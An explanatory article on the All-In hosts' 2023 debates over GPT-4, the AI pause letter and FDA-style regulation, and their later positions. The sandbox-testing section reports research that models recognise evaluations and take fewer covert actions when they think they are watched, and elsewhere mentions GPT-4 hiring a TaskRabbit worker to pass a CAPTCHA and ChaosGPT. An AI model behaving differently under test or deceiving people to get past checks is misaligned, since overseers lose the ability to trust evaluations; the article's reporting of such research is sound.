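# The All-In Podcast on GPT-4 and the AI pause letter: what the hosts said in spring 2023 and since

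## The podcast, GPT-4 and the pause letter

All-In is an American podcast about business, technology and politics. Its hosts, the investors Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, started it in March 2020 and have released an episode most weeks since. Between March and May 2023 they talked at length about artificial intelligence, mainly about OpenAI's newly released model, GPT-4; an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for six months; and whether AI needed its own government regulator. These informal conversations among friends matter because much of the technology industry was listening and because Sacks later advised the White House on AI.

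### The show and its hosts

The four hosts call one another "besties" and spend most of each episode arguing about the news. The median episode in the Play Podcasts directory runs an hour and 24 minutes. Newcomer's *Going All-In on the Tech/Media War*, a newsletter post from about the end of 2022, ranks All-In as the second-most popular technology podcast. About 700 people attended the hosts' first conference, in Miami Beach in May 2022, and by 2026 the show had more than a million YouTube subscribers. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (Sayre and Simonetti, 2025) describes how the show gained influence first in Silicon Valley and only later in Washington.

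Palihapitiya, a former senior executive at Facebook, founded the investment firm Social Capital in 2011. The firm was an early backer of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, so he had money in AI hardware well before ChatGPT. Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal and the first chief executive of Yammer, a workplace messaging company. In 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests largely in business software, where startups were now rushing to build on OpenAI's models. Calacanis began as a technology reporter and became famous as an investor through a very early stake in Uber. He buys small stakes in many young companies, so a boom in AI startups gave him more companies to invest in. Friedberg, a former Google executive, had sold his farm-data company, the Climate Corporation, to Monsanto for $1.1 billion in 2013. In 2023 he ran The Production Board, a holding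 company for food, agriculture and life-science businesses that were more likely to use AI than to sell it.

Private investors do not have to publish their holdings, so any account of the hosts' AI stakes in early 2023 will be incomplete. A person familiar with the show's production told Julia Black of The Information that the four hosts used it to find deals, attract the attention of investors in venture funds, and build their reputations. In January 2023, before GPT-4 came out, they spent about forty minutes of All-In's *Microsoft to invest $10B in OpenAI, generative AI hype, America's over-classification problem* on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the rush of venture capital into AI.

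So the hosts had reasons to like an AI boom, but those reasons didn't necessarily make them opponents of a pause. Most startups of the kind they fund build products on other companies' models, and a freeze on bigger training runs would not have affected those products.

### What GPT-4 was

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. It is a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. OpenAI then used human ratings to tune it to give answers people prefer. GPT-4 could take images as well as text but replied only in text.

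GPT-4's exam results made the news. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the test that would-be lawyers take in many American states. That score was around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best earlier system tuned for the test. It also solved 67.0% of a standard set of short programming tasks, up from 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

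GPT-4 did much worse on some coding tests, ranking below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and solving 3 of 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a coding-practice site. OpenAI warned that it still "hallucinated", meaning that it stated false things as fact. Its bar exam ranking was also lower when measured against a more representative group. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts that a researcher named Martinez made this comparison and put the same score at the 68th percentile of people sitting the July exam. Among qualified attorneys, it ranked below the middle overall and at the 15th percentile on the written parts. GPT-4 was still a real advance on GPT-3.5, but its score did not show that it was better than nine lawyers in ten.

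As of late 2026, publicly available models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Two other parts of OpenAI's report bear more directly on the argument about a pause. The company had forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Larger training runs therefore brought predictable improvement, which a laboratory could plan around. OpenAI admitted that specific abilities were harder to forecast. It also kept GPT-4's size, training data and computing budget secret, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the whole model line, credits OpenAI with publishing strengths and weaknesses side by side. That's fair, but anyone who wanted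 to set a limit at GPT-4's level had no public figure to base it on.

People were already looking beyond chatbots to agents and artificial general intelligence (AGI). An agent is an AI program that chooses its own next steps towards a goal and acts on them, for example through websites and other software. Late in March, OpenAI released plug-ins that connected GPT-4 to outside services. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* described an unnerving result from pre-release tests: left unchecked, the model would hire an unwitting worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep programs out. AGI is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. GPT-4 was not AGI, but several laboratories said openly that they were trying to build it.

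### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated its open letter 22 March 2023. The letter leaked on social media while still under embargo and was widely reported by 29 March. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Most signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

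The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable and cover every important developer. If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Research in general could continue, as could work to make existing systems safer and more accurate.

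Before making its request, the institute asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them. It also asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Unelected technology executives, it wrote, must not make such decisions. To support its case, the institute cited OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems, and replied that "that point is now".

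Laboratories and outside experts were to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with independent auditors checking compliance. Developers were also to help governments set up regulators for AI, tracking of the largest pools of computing power, liability for harm and ways to mark AI-generated content. On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that this wider work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and presented the pause as a way to gather political will.

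The threshold was the weakest part of the letter's drafting. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the first day that nobody had defined "more powerful". The institute responded by using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in. That measure is sensible, and later proposals could build on it, but OpenAI had declined to publish the figure for GPT-4.

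### Who signed

Kahn counted over 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and a day later Mathews (2023) reported more than 1,300 in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*. The total was 27,565 by 5 May 2023 and 31,810 in 2026. Early counts are somewhat unreliable because pranksters had added the names of people who never signed, and the institute had to remove them.

Bengio and Russell signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and a few researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind. Mathews found no signatories from OpenAI. Elon Musk's signature drew the most attention. He had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and since become a critic of the company. He was also the institute's main funder, according to a Forbes report cited by Platformer's columnist. Sacks knew Musk from PayPal, and Calacanis had reportedly joined his inner team at Twitter after Musk bought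 the company. None of the four All-In hosts appears among the roughly 110 prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed in May 2023, but that list is a sample, so a host could have signed without appearing on it.

### The objections

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind these models), called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He thought it could not realistically be carried out without government enforcement, and that enforcement would be worse because officials would be halting a technology they did not understand. Others worried that a pause would let other countries catch up.

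The institute replied that only a handful of developers could train such models, so few parties would have to agree. It suspected that the laboratories would welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop alone. It cited the precedent of biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and worked out safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. It also argued that six months was too short for rivals to catch up.

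That last answer works only if the pause ends after six months, and the institute had just conceded that the work would take longer. With a longer pause, rivals become a concern again. On enforcement, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Ng thought a pause would need governments, and the institute's fallback also relied on them. They disagreed about whether governments could be trusted with the job, and the All-In hosts would argue about the same question that spring.

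The other main complaint was that the institute had focused on the wrong dangers. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that the harms came from the concentration of power in a few hands, damage to the information ecosystem, and wasteful energy use, and had never come from "too powerful" AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected the real trouble to come from ordinary mistakes that would lose people money or hurt them once unreliable models were connected to the internet. He also suspected that the letter would help the companies it was supposed to restrain. His worry was close to what economists call regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the established companies it is meant to control.

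The institute answered that one can care about both kinds of harm, and listed its support for the European Union's AI Act and other measures against present harms. It had a point, since two of the letter's four questions concern propaganda and jobs, and the first work in its footnotes is a paper that Bender co-wrote. This answers the charge of neglect better than the charge of hype. To the latter, the institute replied that it assumed AGI was possible and "sooner than many expected", but acknowledged that it might be wrong. Progress since then has supported that assumption, but it doesn't address Narayanan's suspicion about who would benefit.

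### What came of it

No AI lab announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Mathews had doubted from the start that companies with billions of dollars invested in their models would stop. The companies continued their work, and OpenAI has since developed GPT-5 and later models.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from September 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The ban has no set end date, whereas the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the letter.

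### "AI doomer"

The label "AI doomer" also came into wide use in the weeks around the letter. It describes someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe or human extinction, and it is usually dismissive. Bender's criticism of the letter appeared in Platformer as a complaint about "doomer-ism".

The clearest example of what people had in mind is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little, though he thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. He was concerned about what happens after AI becomes smarter than people, and wrote that if the work continued on its present course, "everyone will die". He wanted to "shut it all down", and near the end of the article he said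 nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. Readers who discussed the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people worried about AI risk write, noted that it had come up at a White House press briefing. One of them was alarmed by the article and took it as a call for pre-emptive military strikes.

The label "doomer" lumps together very different views. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide halt backed by force. Bengio had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was building AI but had told a venture capital event that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". A listener who heard "doomer" in the spring of 2023 could not tell which of these views the speaker was rejecting. The All-In hosts discussed the letter on 31 March, two days after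 the TIME article appeared.

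## 31 March 2023: the hosts respond to GPT-4 and the letter

All-In released episode 122 on 31 March 2023, seventeen days after GPT-4 came out and two days after the pause letter made the news. AI took up about 69 of its 85 minutes. The show notes for *E122* list a segment on GPT-4 and OpenAI's new plug-ins, another on whether Google or OpenAI would win, and 26 minutes on "reaching and containing AGI" and the jobs AI might destroy. They link to the letter but don't record who argued what.

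Two automated summaries, All-In Podcast Summary's *E122* (2023) and Summify's *E122* (2023), give some of the arguments. Both contain few quotations, and Summify misnames an essay by Sacks, so they are only a guide to the gist of the conversation.

Sacks had used GPT-4 to help write that essay, *The Give-to-Get Model for AI Startups*, which is about how startups can obtain training data that their rivals don't have. According to Summify, he used the model as a research assistant and writing partner and found that it saved him a lot of time.

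The plug-ins let ChatGPT look up restaurants on the booking site OpenTable, for example. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT plugins*, thought they could launch a thousand startups or make them obsolete, so startup investors had reason to care about the outcome.

All-In Podcast Summary reports that Friedberg, who once worked at Google, pointed to bureaucracy and regulatory scrutiny as obstacles to its success in AI, while Palihapitiya blamed middle management. But Google also had enormous amounts of data and a huge audience. The hosts recalled Microsoft Teams' competition with Slack, where reaching customers could matter more than having the better product. They spent nearly 24 minutes on the AI race, which the letter asked every competitor to halt at once.

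### The letter and AGI

Neither the show notes nor the summaries attribute a verdict on the letter to any particular host. Summify mentions Musk, Wozniak and the DeepMind researchers who signed, and the fear of losing control to superintelligent machines, but it doesn't identify which hosts shared that fear or attribute an AGI forecast to anyone. The hosts may well have taken sides on air, but their individual views of the letter in March remain unknown, and it would be a mistake to infer them from what they said later.

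The episode offers slightly more evidence of the hosts' attitude to government, because it ended with a discussion of the RESTRICT Act, a Senate bill that its supporters presented as protection against foreign threats such as TikTok. According to All-In Podcast Summary, Sacks called it a "bait and switch" because it would restrict Americans, and Friedberg feared for the open internet. The group preferred removing TikTok from app stores. But this was distrust of one broad bill, and the letter asked laboratories to stop voluntarily before it asked governments to step in, so a host could consistently have disliked the bill and supported the pause.

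The AGI segment also touched on AI that improves itself. The idea is that a system good enough at AI research could design a better successor, which could design a better one still, until progress became too fast for people to follow. Much of the case for a pause depends on how likely this is. If progress could suddenly speed up, safety rules have to be in place beforehand, whereas someone who expects slow, visible progress can write them as problems appear.

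Two weeks later, in All-In Podcast's *E124*, Palihapitiya remarked on "how fast the recursion is with AI". He used the word in a milder sense, to describe people building quickly on one another's tools, which can happen without any model redesigning itself. Apple had taken a year to follow the first iPhone with the second, he said, whereas AI breakthroughs now arrived within days or weeks.

Palihapitiya also came closest to forecasting AGI in that conversation, saying "it's going to take decades for agents to replace good judgment". Sacks thought AI was still years away from replacing entire teams, but didn't know how many. Neither man gave a date for AGI, but Palihapitiya's remark implies that he thought it was a long way off, since an AI without good judgment could hardly do most intellectual work as well as people.

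### Jobs and human judgment

According to All-In Podcast Summary, Palihapitiya had argued in March that AI differed from earlier technology because it could replace human judgment in "closed-loop" systems, and he gave medical diagnosis as his example. In engineering, a closed-loop system uses the results of one decision to make the next. Diagnosis fits fairly well, since later tests often show whether the first answer was right. Tractors and spreadsheets took over labour and calculation but left the decisions to people. If AI makes the decisions too, workers have fewer tasks left to move to.

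This seems to clash with his April view that AI would not replace human judgment for decades, but his remarks about programmers on the April All-In Podcast help to reconcile the two. He said developers no longer had good judgment, because coding had become like chess, where software can find the best move in any position. Once everyone has access to the best answer, an expert's skill at finding it is worth little. So he seems to have expected AI to take over first where an answer is plainly right or wrong, and much later elsewhere.

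Models have since become very good at coding, and their recent mathematical proofs fit the pattern because a computer can check a proof. Medicine is a harder case because a doctor also has to decide which tests are worth putting a patient through, and there may be no single right answer. Palihapitiya would be right about diagnosis only if hospitals let AI make the decision and employed fewer doctors as a result. An accurate model wouldn't be enough, since doctors could use it and keep their jobs.

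Sacks replied in March that AI would raise productivity and create new opportunities, not just eliminate jobs. In April, Palihapitiya said he could no longer see why a startup would need 40 or 50 people to build the first version of its product when three or four could do it. Sacks answered that the founders should have been building the first version themselves anyway. He saw AI as "a tool that gives a human leverage" because he thought it was very hard to replace everything a salesperson, marketer or coder does.

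That last point is true, but a company can employ fewer people without automating anyone's whole job. If AI does half of each coder's work, five coders can produce what ten did before. All ten keep their jobs only if customers want twice as much software. Sacks would therefore have to show that demand grows as fast as output per worker, or that the people who lose their jobs find new work at similar pay.

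Friedberg compared AI with earlier technological transitions while accepting that it had capabilities they lacked. That weakens the comparison, because people displaced by earlier machines could move to work that machines did badly, and Friedberg would have to show that enough such work will remain. His forecast in April makes this harder to show. He estimated that making a simple video game had gone from a few hundred years of human labour to a single day, and suggested that people might eventually describe the software they wanted and have an AI produce it. "You don't even need companies" to make some software, he said, which leaves open what those companies' workers would do instead.

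The March summaries don't include a position on jobs from Calacanis. In April he described a program that would find sales leads, write to them and book product demonstrations, "eliminating a bunch of jobs". He also told a story about two developers who had been coding together with ChatGPT. The stronger one told the other that she was now as productive as an elite programmer and that his own "superpower" was gone.

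The All-In Podcast show notes for March also link to a post titled "I lost everything that made me love my job" on Reddit's forum for Blender, a 3D graphics program. Summify says the post is about a 3D artist who lost their role to the image generator Midjourney, but the title suggests that the artist still had a job and no longer enjoyed it. Employment figures would not reflect that loss, whichever host was right about the number of jobs.

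## April and May 2023: should AI have a regulator like the FDA?

Two weeks later the hosts argued about how the government should regulate AI. Palihapitiya had tweeted that AI needed a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the tweet had more than 1.2 million views by the time they recorded episode 124. The show notes for 14 April list 35 minutes on "How to regulate AI?" (All-In, 2023). The automatic transcript of the All-In Podcast has no speaker labels, but the hosts use one another's names often enough to show who made most of the main points.

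### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

AutoGPT, an open-source program that let GPT-4 write and follow its own task list, was new since March. It was about two weeks old and already had around 45,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Sacks explained that ChatGPT relies on a person to read each answer and write the next prompt, while AutoGPT writes the next prompt itself. A friend of his, a developer, had told AutoGPT to act as an event planner and asked for a weekend wine tasting in Healdsburg, in California's wine country, that would suit children and adults who weren't drinking. AutoGPT broke the request into tasks, and each time it finished one, it added another to the end of the list based on what it had found so far. It searched for venues, chose one with a lawn and bocce, and drew up a schedule, a budget and a checklist. The friend planned to use the venue.

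ChaosGPT was a version of AutoGPT whose author had given it the goal of destroying humanity. Sacks called it "kind of a joke", and one of the hosts noted that an early item on its checklist was to stay within the law. Palihapitiya thought it naive to laugh, because somebody could just as easily tell an agent to exploit an unpatched flaw in Windows, hack into a plane and bring it down, and would no longer need a hacker's skills to do it.

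### Palihapitiya's plan

Palihapitiya wanted AI models to pass a regulator's review before their makers could release them to the public. "There is no world in which this will be unregulated," he said, so the choice was between creating a new expert body and stretching old laws to cover AI.

Palihapitiya's example of old law was Section 230, a 1996 provision that says a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, so most lawsuits over those posts fail. Congress wrote it before modern social media existed and has amended it only narrowly since. That spring the Supreme Court was considering whether it protected YouTube's recommendations, and Palihapitiya thought elderly judges were the last people who should decide such things. He expected the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission to stretch some old statute to cover AI until the Court had to step in. On 18 May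 the justices disposed of the YouTube case without ruling on Section 230. That outcome supports his complaint that courts leave technology law unsettled, but not his fear that they would rewrite it.

Palihapitiya liked the FDA because it works at arm's length from the president, hires specialists, and has many routes to approval, some taking days and others years. An AI regulator would test programs in a sandbox, a closed computer environment where examiners can watch a program's behaviour before letting it onto the open internet. He had used sandboxes when he ran Facebook's platform for outside developers. Developers submitted code, and his team ran it in isolation before telling them whether it could go live. For AI, he imagined a sealed-off copy of the internet where trained examiners could probably judge an agent within weeks. The government would force Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other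 companies that rent out AI chips to apply the examiners' decision.

He accepted that this would slow down small developers, because he thought "AGI type outcomes" were bad enough to justify it. He had just said that agents would need decades to replace good judgment, so he wasn't predicting AGI soon.

### Friedberg's objection

Friedberg asked what exactly the regulator would control. Palihapitiya conceded that people could run whatever they liked on their own computers. Friedberg replied that an attacker would do that, or rent servers in a country without the rule. Palihapitiya answered that American networks would come to block traffic from places whose oversight wasn't trusted. Friedberg thought this would mean monitoring and firewalls across the whole internet, which would end the open internet.

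Calacanis tried to help Palihapitiya with an analogy. Anyone may build a car without brakes and drive it around their own land in Napa, but a car for the public road has to meet safety standards. But an agent's web requests can look much like anyone else's, which makes them harder for police to spot than a car. Friedberg made the stronger argument, because a rule for American hosting companies would restrain careless users and law-abiding businesses but do least to stop the determined attacker in Palihapitiya's example.

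Friedberg preferred punishing harmful acts to regulating the tools. Hacking into bank accounts is already a crime, he said, and nobody regulates Microsoft Word because people forge letters with it. He added that GPT-4 was by some estimates only a few terabytes, small enough for a hard drive or even an iPhone, so anyone could run it anywhere. He was wrong about GPT-4, because OpenAI had not released the model and running something that size takes far more computing power than a phone has. His description better fit the open models that were starting to appear.

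He also doubted that 180-odd countries would ever regulate together, given how badly they had coordinated on climate change. Someone, almost certainly Palihapitiya, replied that they didn't need to. The United States, Europe, Japan and China each have their own drug regulator, and their rules overlap a good deal. Separate regulators work for drugs because a company has to deal with a country's regulator to sell there, but they work less well against a criminal who has nothing to sell. Friedberg's approach also has trouble with such a criminal, who may live in a country that won't extradite him, and it acts only after the harm is done.

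### Too early, or time for self-regulation?

Sacks agreed that AI would one day be as powerful as Palihapitiya feared, but he objected that nobody could yet write the test. AI had no equivalent of the double-blind trial used by drug regulators, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug until the results are in. An examiner would see that AutoGPT could plan wine tastings, but would have to guess what every future user might ask it to do.

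Palihapitiya replied that drug trials aren't standardised either, because each company negotiates with the FDA over what its trial will measure. He bet that if the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI had to agree on whether a model was sound, they would find a systematic way to test it. This only partly answers Sacks. A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular condition, which determines what the trial should measure, but a general-purpose model has no defined set of uses. The Facebook comparison has the same weakness, because an agent's behaviour depends heavily on instructions it receives after the review.

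Sacks also defended permissionless innovation, the freedom to build and release a product without first asking an authority. He credited it with 25 years of progress in software. If Washington had an approval process, he said, big donors would get their projects through, while the next Mark Zuckerberg, working in a dorm room, would not know where to start. He argued that nobody founds a drug company in a garage, because it takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Palihapitiya thought most of that cost came from testing compounds on large and varied groups of people, which AI would not require. He also pointed out that biotech researchers are free to experiment until they want to sell a product. Both points are fair, but neither answers Sacks's concern about donors, who would still have reason to lobby the officials making the decision even if the review were cheap.

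Calacanis took a position between them. He wanted the industry to regulate itself immediately, as Hollywood does with film ratings, so that the government would not step in with a "massive heavy hand". Sacks also hoped that safety teams at companies such as OpenAI would set sensible limits. But Calacanis thought people could already do great harm with these tools, while Sacks wanted to see how well the companies' own guardrails worked, though he said, "I'm not saying regulate never."

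Film ratings work because most cinemas and studios follow them. The closest equivalent to cinemas in AI would be the big laboratories and hosting companies, which could refuse to serve an unsafe agent. But a criminal could bypass them by using a downloaded model, which will run whether or not its user has agreed to a code of conduct.

### Can a sandbox show that a model is safe?

Testing a model in a sandbox can reveal danger. OpenAI's pre-release tests had already shown that GPT-4 would hire a worker to get past a CAPTCHA. Testers now have more to look for. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that advanced models of theirs "went rogue".

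Passing is harder to interpret. Palihapitiya assumed that an agent would behave the same way in the closed copy of the internet as in the real one. Needham and colleagues tested part of that assumption in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work, the kind of system Palihapitiya wanted to put in the sandbox, than on transcripts of ordinary chat.

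*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that recognising a test affects how models behave. Models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from a user or secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. So a model that behaves well in a sandbox may do so partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

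The trial is still useful. Examiners can measure whether a model can find software flaws or obeys a plainly criminal request, and they can make the sandbox more realistic. A failure remains good grounds for holding a model back. But Palihapitiya was too confident when he said examiners could "easily" work out whether an agent was good or bad. Sacks was right that there was no gold standard, and the later research suggests a reason he didn't give, which is that a model may be able to tell it's in a trial, while a patient in a double-blind trial can't tell which pill is real.

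### Phishing and defence

Calacanis's main fear was phishing, the use of fake websites and messages to steal passwords. An agent could build endless imitations of a bank's login page, email everyone, and improve its messages based on which ones fooled people. He thought criminals could multiply fraud tenfold relatively easily, and spoke of a "global financial collapse". During the recording he found a tweet from a developer whose agent was building and launching websites with working logins. Sacks said this was far from bringing down the banking system.

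Sacks expected defenders to get AI too. He cited Bitcoin as a precedent. People had once dismissed it as money for drug dealers, but then a company called Chainalysis learned to trace payments and police began to make arrests. The hosts enjoyed the case of James Zhong, who had exploited a bug in the drug market Silk Road to withdraw more bitcoin than he had put in. Investigators eventually found the keys to his fortune in his house, some of them in a popcorn tin. But it took them years, and they succeeded because Bitcoin keeps a permanent public record of every payment, while phishing leaves no such record.

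Sacks also thought the police's own AI would spot large-scale phishing fairly easily. A larger campaign is more visible, but the agent Calacanis described would keep learning which messages got through, so it could learn to evade filters as well as fool people. Defensive tools also protect only those who have installed them. Calacanis's tenfold figure was a guess, and Sacks relied on a single precedent from a different kind of crime, so their exchange didn't settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

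### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside IBM's Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus of New York University. He proposed a new agency that would license work on AI above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. Econlib, a free-market website, quotes the New York Times's summary of the proposal, which also includes safety rules and tests that models would have to pass before release. Palihapitiya would have let people build whatever they liked in the lab, but under Altman's plan a company would need permission to develop a large model.

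The hosts discussed this in episode 129, on 19 May. This account of who argued what relies mainly on two automated summaries, whose quotations may not be exact. According to All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E129* (2023), Sacks said Altman had gone "straight for the end game" of regulatory capture. Sacks had predicted in April that approval would favour the politically connected, and he now had OpenAI in mind.

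Others made the same charge that week. Econlib argued that OpenAI could use a licence to keep out competitors rather than outdo them, and *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from the conservative campaign group Americans for Prosperity, called the plan a "regulatory moat". Licensing would certainly have cost OpenAI less than it cost a newcomer. But Altman also told the senators that the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. A threshold based on scale would have spared most startups and mainly threatened companies trying to catch up with OpenAI.

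Altman's later testimony complicates the charge. In May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. If OpenAI wanted licensing in 2023 to lock in its lead, it is odd that he later opposed a similar requirement. He may have changed his mind, or decided that China was now the rival to worry about. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reports that he based his argument on the race with China. Sacks may still have been right about 2023, but a desire for regulatory capture doesn't by itself explain what Altman said at both hearings.

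### Open models and the nuclear comparison

Friedberg's case was stronger in May than in April. His argument no longer depended on GPT-4 fitting on an iPhone, because models that anyone could download were getting smaller and better. Summify's *E129* mentions Meta's Llama and a new open model from the startup MosaicML, and compares checking them all to auditing every upgrade of Linux, the free operating system that volunteers and companies constantly modify. Friedberg predicted that within five or ten years, models would run on people's own devices and change every day, and regulators would have no good way to keep track of them.

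All-In Predictions' *E129* (2025), a page that scores the hosts' forecasts, judged in November 2025 that it was too soon to say. It noted that Apple ran a small model on its phones and sent harder tasks to its servers, and that the European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies that make general-purpose models rather than tracking every copy. The Act's approach partly answers Friedberg, since a regulator can inspect a handful of large developers without knowing what is on anyone's laptop, but it doesn't help once someone has downloaded a capable model.

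The comparison with nuclear technology, which All-In (2023) lists among the episode's topics, has the same problem. Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium, which is hard to make and can't be copied. The closest equivalent in AI is the huge stock of chips needed to train the largest models, but a finished model is a file that can be copied. So the comparison supports Altman's idea of licensing big developers better than it supports policing everyone who uses AI. Altman has since used the comparison as the basis for a proposed international body that would certify countries and companies, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that critics again fear regulatory capture.

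### The White House meeting and Palihapitiya's position

The show notes for episode 129 also advertise "insider insights" from a White House meeting on AI. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris had met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023) reports that they discussed openness about AI systems, how to check that the systems were safe and effective, and how to protect them against attacks. Palihapitiya wanted his examiners to do something close to the second of these, but the meeting did not create a regulator. The insider's account is harder to assess because neither the notes nor the summaries identify the insider or the host who relayed it.

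Palihapitiya still wanted oversight after Altman's testimony. All-In Podcast Summary says he supported it, against Sacks, and remarked that Silicon Valley was warier of a technology than Wall Street for the first time in modern history. It describes what he wanted as "thoughtful oversight", which is milder than the FDA-style approval he had demanded in April. The softer wording may be the summary's own, so it isn't good evidence that he had given up the sandbox or the new agency. Calacanis's view in May is even less clear, because neither summary gives his response to Altman's proposed licence. In 2026 the Trump administration revived the idea of government review before release, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes.

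## How each host's position changed, June 2023 to December 2026

### Sacks in the White House

Sacks was the only one of the four to take a government job. In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, picked him to lead White House policy on AI and cryptocurrency, and reporters began calling him the "AI czar". He held that post until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The council gives advice and has no power to make rules.

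In April 2023 he thought it was too early to regulate AI, though he didn't rule it out for good. In office he became much harsher about people who wanted rules. On All-In in May 2025 he attacked an "AI doomer ecosystem" and effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them think preventing an AI catastrophe is among the most important things anyone can do, and the movement's donors have funded a good deal of AI safety research and advocacy. That shared funding is a fair reason to ask whether supposedly separate groups are independent, but it has no bearing on whether their predictions about AI are right.

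In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." In the same X post, he blamed it for a rush of state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that hurting startups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. He added that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups but a weaker one where large challengers are concerned, since they would have to comply and the cost could matter more to them than to Anthropic.

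Sacks, who in 2023 had wanted to wait and see before regulating AI, also worked to stop the states from regulating it. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, the White House turned to an executive order. In the order, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress.

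On 30 November 2025 the New York Times alleged that Sacks's policies stood to benefit him and his friends. It counted 708 technology investments that he had kept, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. White House ethics waivers had allowed him to do the job while holding some of these interests. Sacks rejected the charge in the All-In episode *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?* (2025), released on 6 December. He argued that government service had cost him money and that the article was meant to scare experienced people away from serving.

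The first answer does little to rule out a conflict of interest, because an official can lose money overall and still make decisions that affect the assets he kept. But a list of holdings doesn't show that he made any decision for his own gain, and he had argued against government approval of AI models long before he had any power over it.

### Sacks and the industry regulator

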